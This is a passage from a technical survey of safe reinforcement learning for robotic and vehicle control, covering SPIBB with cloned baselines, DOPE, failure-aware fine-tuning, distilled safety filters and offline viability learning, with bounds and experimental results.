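where ζ shrinks as N_min grows. A larger N_min also forces the policy to copy the baseline more often.

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the data instead, which is behaviour cloning. They prove that the guarantee still holds relative to the true baseline, with an addition to ζ of

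(2R/(1 − γ)) · √((3·|X|·|A| + 4·ln(1/δ'))/(2N))

R is the largest reward per step, |X| the number of states and N the number of recorded runs. The risk that the guarantee fails rises from δ to δ + 2δ'. Changing N_min does not affect this term. Otherwise, as Simão and colleagues observe, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do at least as well as that policy. The term depends on the number of runs because many steps from a few runs may still give a poor estimate of the baseline.

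For 50 states, four actions, 2,000 runs and δ' = 2.5%, the extra term is 78% of the largest possible return. Reducing it to 1% would take about 12 million runs. Even with a known baseline, the original bound on ζ is useless at the settings used in the 50-state experiments (N_min = 7 and δ = 5%), because it allows a loss larger than any possible return.

The method works far better than the bounds suggest. In the 50-state problems, policies built on the estimated baseline earned slightly more on average than those built on the true one. Simão and colleagues also tested a simulated helicopter with nine thrust settings. They made 1,000 datasets of each size from a fixed baseline and trained a network to clone it:

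| Policy | Average return, 3,000 steps of data | Beat the baseline | Average return, 10,000 steps | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 | | 2.27 | |
| Clone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, clone | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft SPIBB, clone | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
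| Deep Q-learning without a baseline | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

With enough data, improving the cloned policy more than made up for what cloning had lost. An engineer who has the controller's formula is still better off using it as the baseline, because this gives better results at both sizes and removes the extra term.

"Safe" here means that the return is unlikely to fall. A higher return does not mean fewer accidents. A helicopter run ends with a reward of −1 if the speed exceeds a limit, and can otherwise earn up to 10. A policy that broke the limit in 20% of runs and earned 4.5 in the others would average 3.4, well above the baseline's 2.27. Simão and colleagues report returns but not how often the helicopter broke the limit.

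An engineer could make the guarantee apply to safety by defining the return as −1 for an unsafe run and 0 otherwise. But ζ would then have to be smaller than the acceptable risk, perhaps 0.01, and the program would no longer learn to improve performance.

### A baseline with room below the limit

A second group of methods treats safety as a separate cost with its own limit. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the program is given a baseline policy and the value of its expected cost per run, C_b, which must be strictly below the limit C. SOOPER uses cautious prior policies for a similar purpose.

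DOPE estimates the machine's behaviour from counts of what happened after each action in each state. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, but it also adds a penalty to their estimated cost, so that a policy passes only if it would be safe even with unfavourable errors in the estimates. Early in learning these penalties are so large that no policy may pass, which is why the program needs the baseline. Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Over K episodes, the total shortfall in performance compared with the best safe policy grows in proportion to

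√K / (C − C_b)

A baseline with little room below the limit therefore makes learning slow.

Imitation errors shrink the gap between the safety limit and the policy's average number of unsafe steps. Suppose the limit is one unsafe step per run and the PID controller with its exploration noise averages 0.6, a gap of 0.4. If a clone's errors add Δ = 0.3, the gap falls to 0.1. The bound on the shortfall then quadruples, and reaching a given average shortfall takes 16 times as many episodes. At Δ = 0.4 there is no gap, and the theorem does not apply.

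It is worse if the engineer enters the controller's cost of 0.6 for a clone whose true cost is 1.1, because the program then breaks the limit from the first episode in which it runs the baseline. Theory rarely gives a useful value for Δ. In the earlier 500-step example, Ross and Bagnell's bound allowed an increase of 25. So the engineer has to measure the clone's cost, preferably in a simulator, or avoid the increase by using the controller as the baseline. DOPE handles only finite sets of states and actions, so a controller for the pole would first need a coarse grid.

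### Counting violations during fine-tuning

Papers on fine-tuning often report only the reward, which can hide accidents. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) measured both reward and accidents for a driving planner trained by imitation. After fine-tuning with a reward that favoured progress, the planner drove further but collided more and left the drivable area more often. Both problems began to ease later in training, but the planner kept the aggressive style it had learned. Fine-tuning with a reward dominated by safety and reaching the right endpoint preserved the planner's safety but left it conservative.

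Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, counted failures that would need human help, such as knocking over a vase or pushing an object out of reach. They cloned a robot arm's policy from 20 demonstrations per task and fine-tuned it for a million steps in simulation. A learned model predicted the risk that the policy's next few actions would lead to failure, and when that risk was too high, a separate recovery policy acted instead. They had cloned the recovery policy from 120 demonstrations of escapes from near-failures and kept it fixed.

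The method reduced failures by an average of 43.6% compared with fine-tuning alone. Learning was still unsafe, with between 879 and 3,393 episodes ending in failure across the four tasks. On a real robot arm, failures over 50 training episodes fell by 73.1%. The model also had to learn to recognize failure from examples, which the researchers produced by adding noise to the simulated policy and by steering the real arm into failures by hand. If failure would break the machine, those examples would have to come from a simulator.

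Learning without any violations has required either a valid safety check on every action or a set of policies that are all safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations across two tasks and five random seeds with a filter that simulates the consequences of each action. The policies it trained were not clones, but a valid filter works with any policy. The paper also proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that learning eventually reaches. Tsai and colleagues used a set of safe policies, their table of quadcopter gains, and also recorded no violations.

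Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, examine what happens when a safety filter is removed after training. Their simulated robots share a space with obstacles, and a filter based on control barrier functions corrects unsafe actions throughout training. Robots trained this way with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The filter had mapped many different proposed actions to the same safe one, so the policy never learned to distinguish the dangerous proposals from the safe ones.

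The paper's own method learns only from the actions the robots actually carried out. It also places simulated robots close to obstacles and to each other, so no real robot has to visit these states, and trains the policy to imitate a hand-designed reference controller with the filter applied. Policies that used only local measurements had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, which supports a collision rate below 0.17% at 95% confidence. Policies that received the full scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the hardest setting.

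The training objective weighs reward against imitation of the filtered controller. Giving reward more weight raised the share of robots that reached their goals from 93.2% to 97.9%, but collisions increased when the researchers used the policies in larger teams than in training. The trade-off between reward and safety therefore returned once the filter was removed.

Their theory measures closeness by ν, the amount by which the unfiltered policy's action falls short of the filter's safety condition. This measure suits safety better than the KL divergence does. The condition is h' ≥ −α·h, where h is the barrier function and α is now the filter's rate constant. If ν never exceeds ν_max, then for robots whose commands set their velocities directly, h never falls below −ν_max/α. This bound has no factor T, so it holds however long the run lasts, and a change that earns reward without increasing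 ν does not weaken it. With α = 2 per second and a safety margin of 5 cm, for example, the policy could break the condition by up to 10 cm/s at every step without a collision.

But training again reduces only an average of ν². Gadipudi and colleagues use this average to bound the chance of collision at each step, provided the training states cover the states the policy reaches in use. A guarantee for every run would require a bound on ν in every state, which is as hard to prove as a uniform bound on the imitation error.

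The same difficulty appears when a program learns from data alone which actions are safe. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) train classifiers to recognise states from which the system can stay safe for one more step, then two, and so on. They prove a guarantee for deterministic systems. If, from every state in some set, the behaviour policy has at least a fixed probability of taking a safe step that stays in the set, then the learned region includes the whole set and no state from which safety is impossible. The proof also requires the classifiers' probability estimates to be accurate within fixed limits at every state they are applied to.

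Even a perfect result of this kind would show only that a safe action exists, and a policy close to the behaviour policy might not take it. Wang and Zhang therefore check each action of a cloned policy as it runs and choose another candidate if the check fails. On all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, this kept the average cost within the limit. It also gave the lowest average cost across the tasks of the methods they compared.
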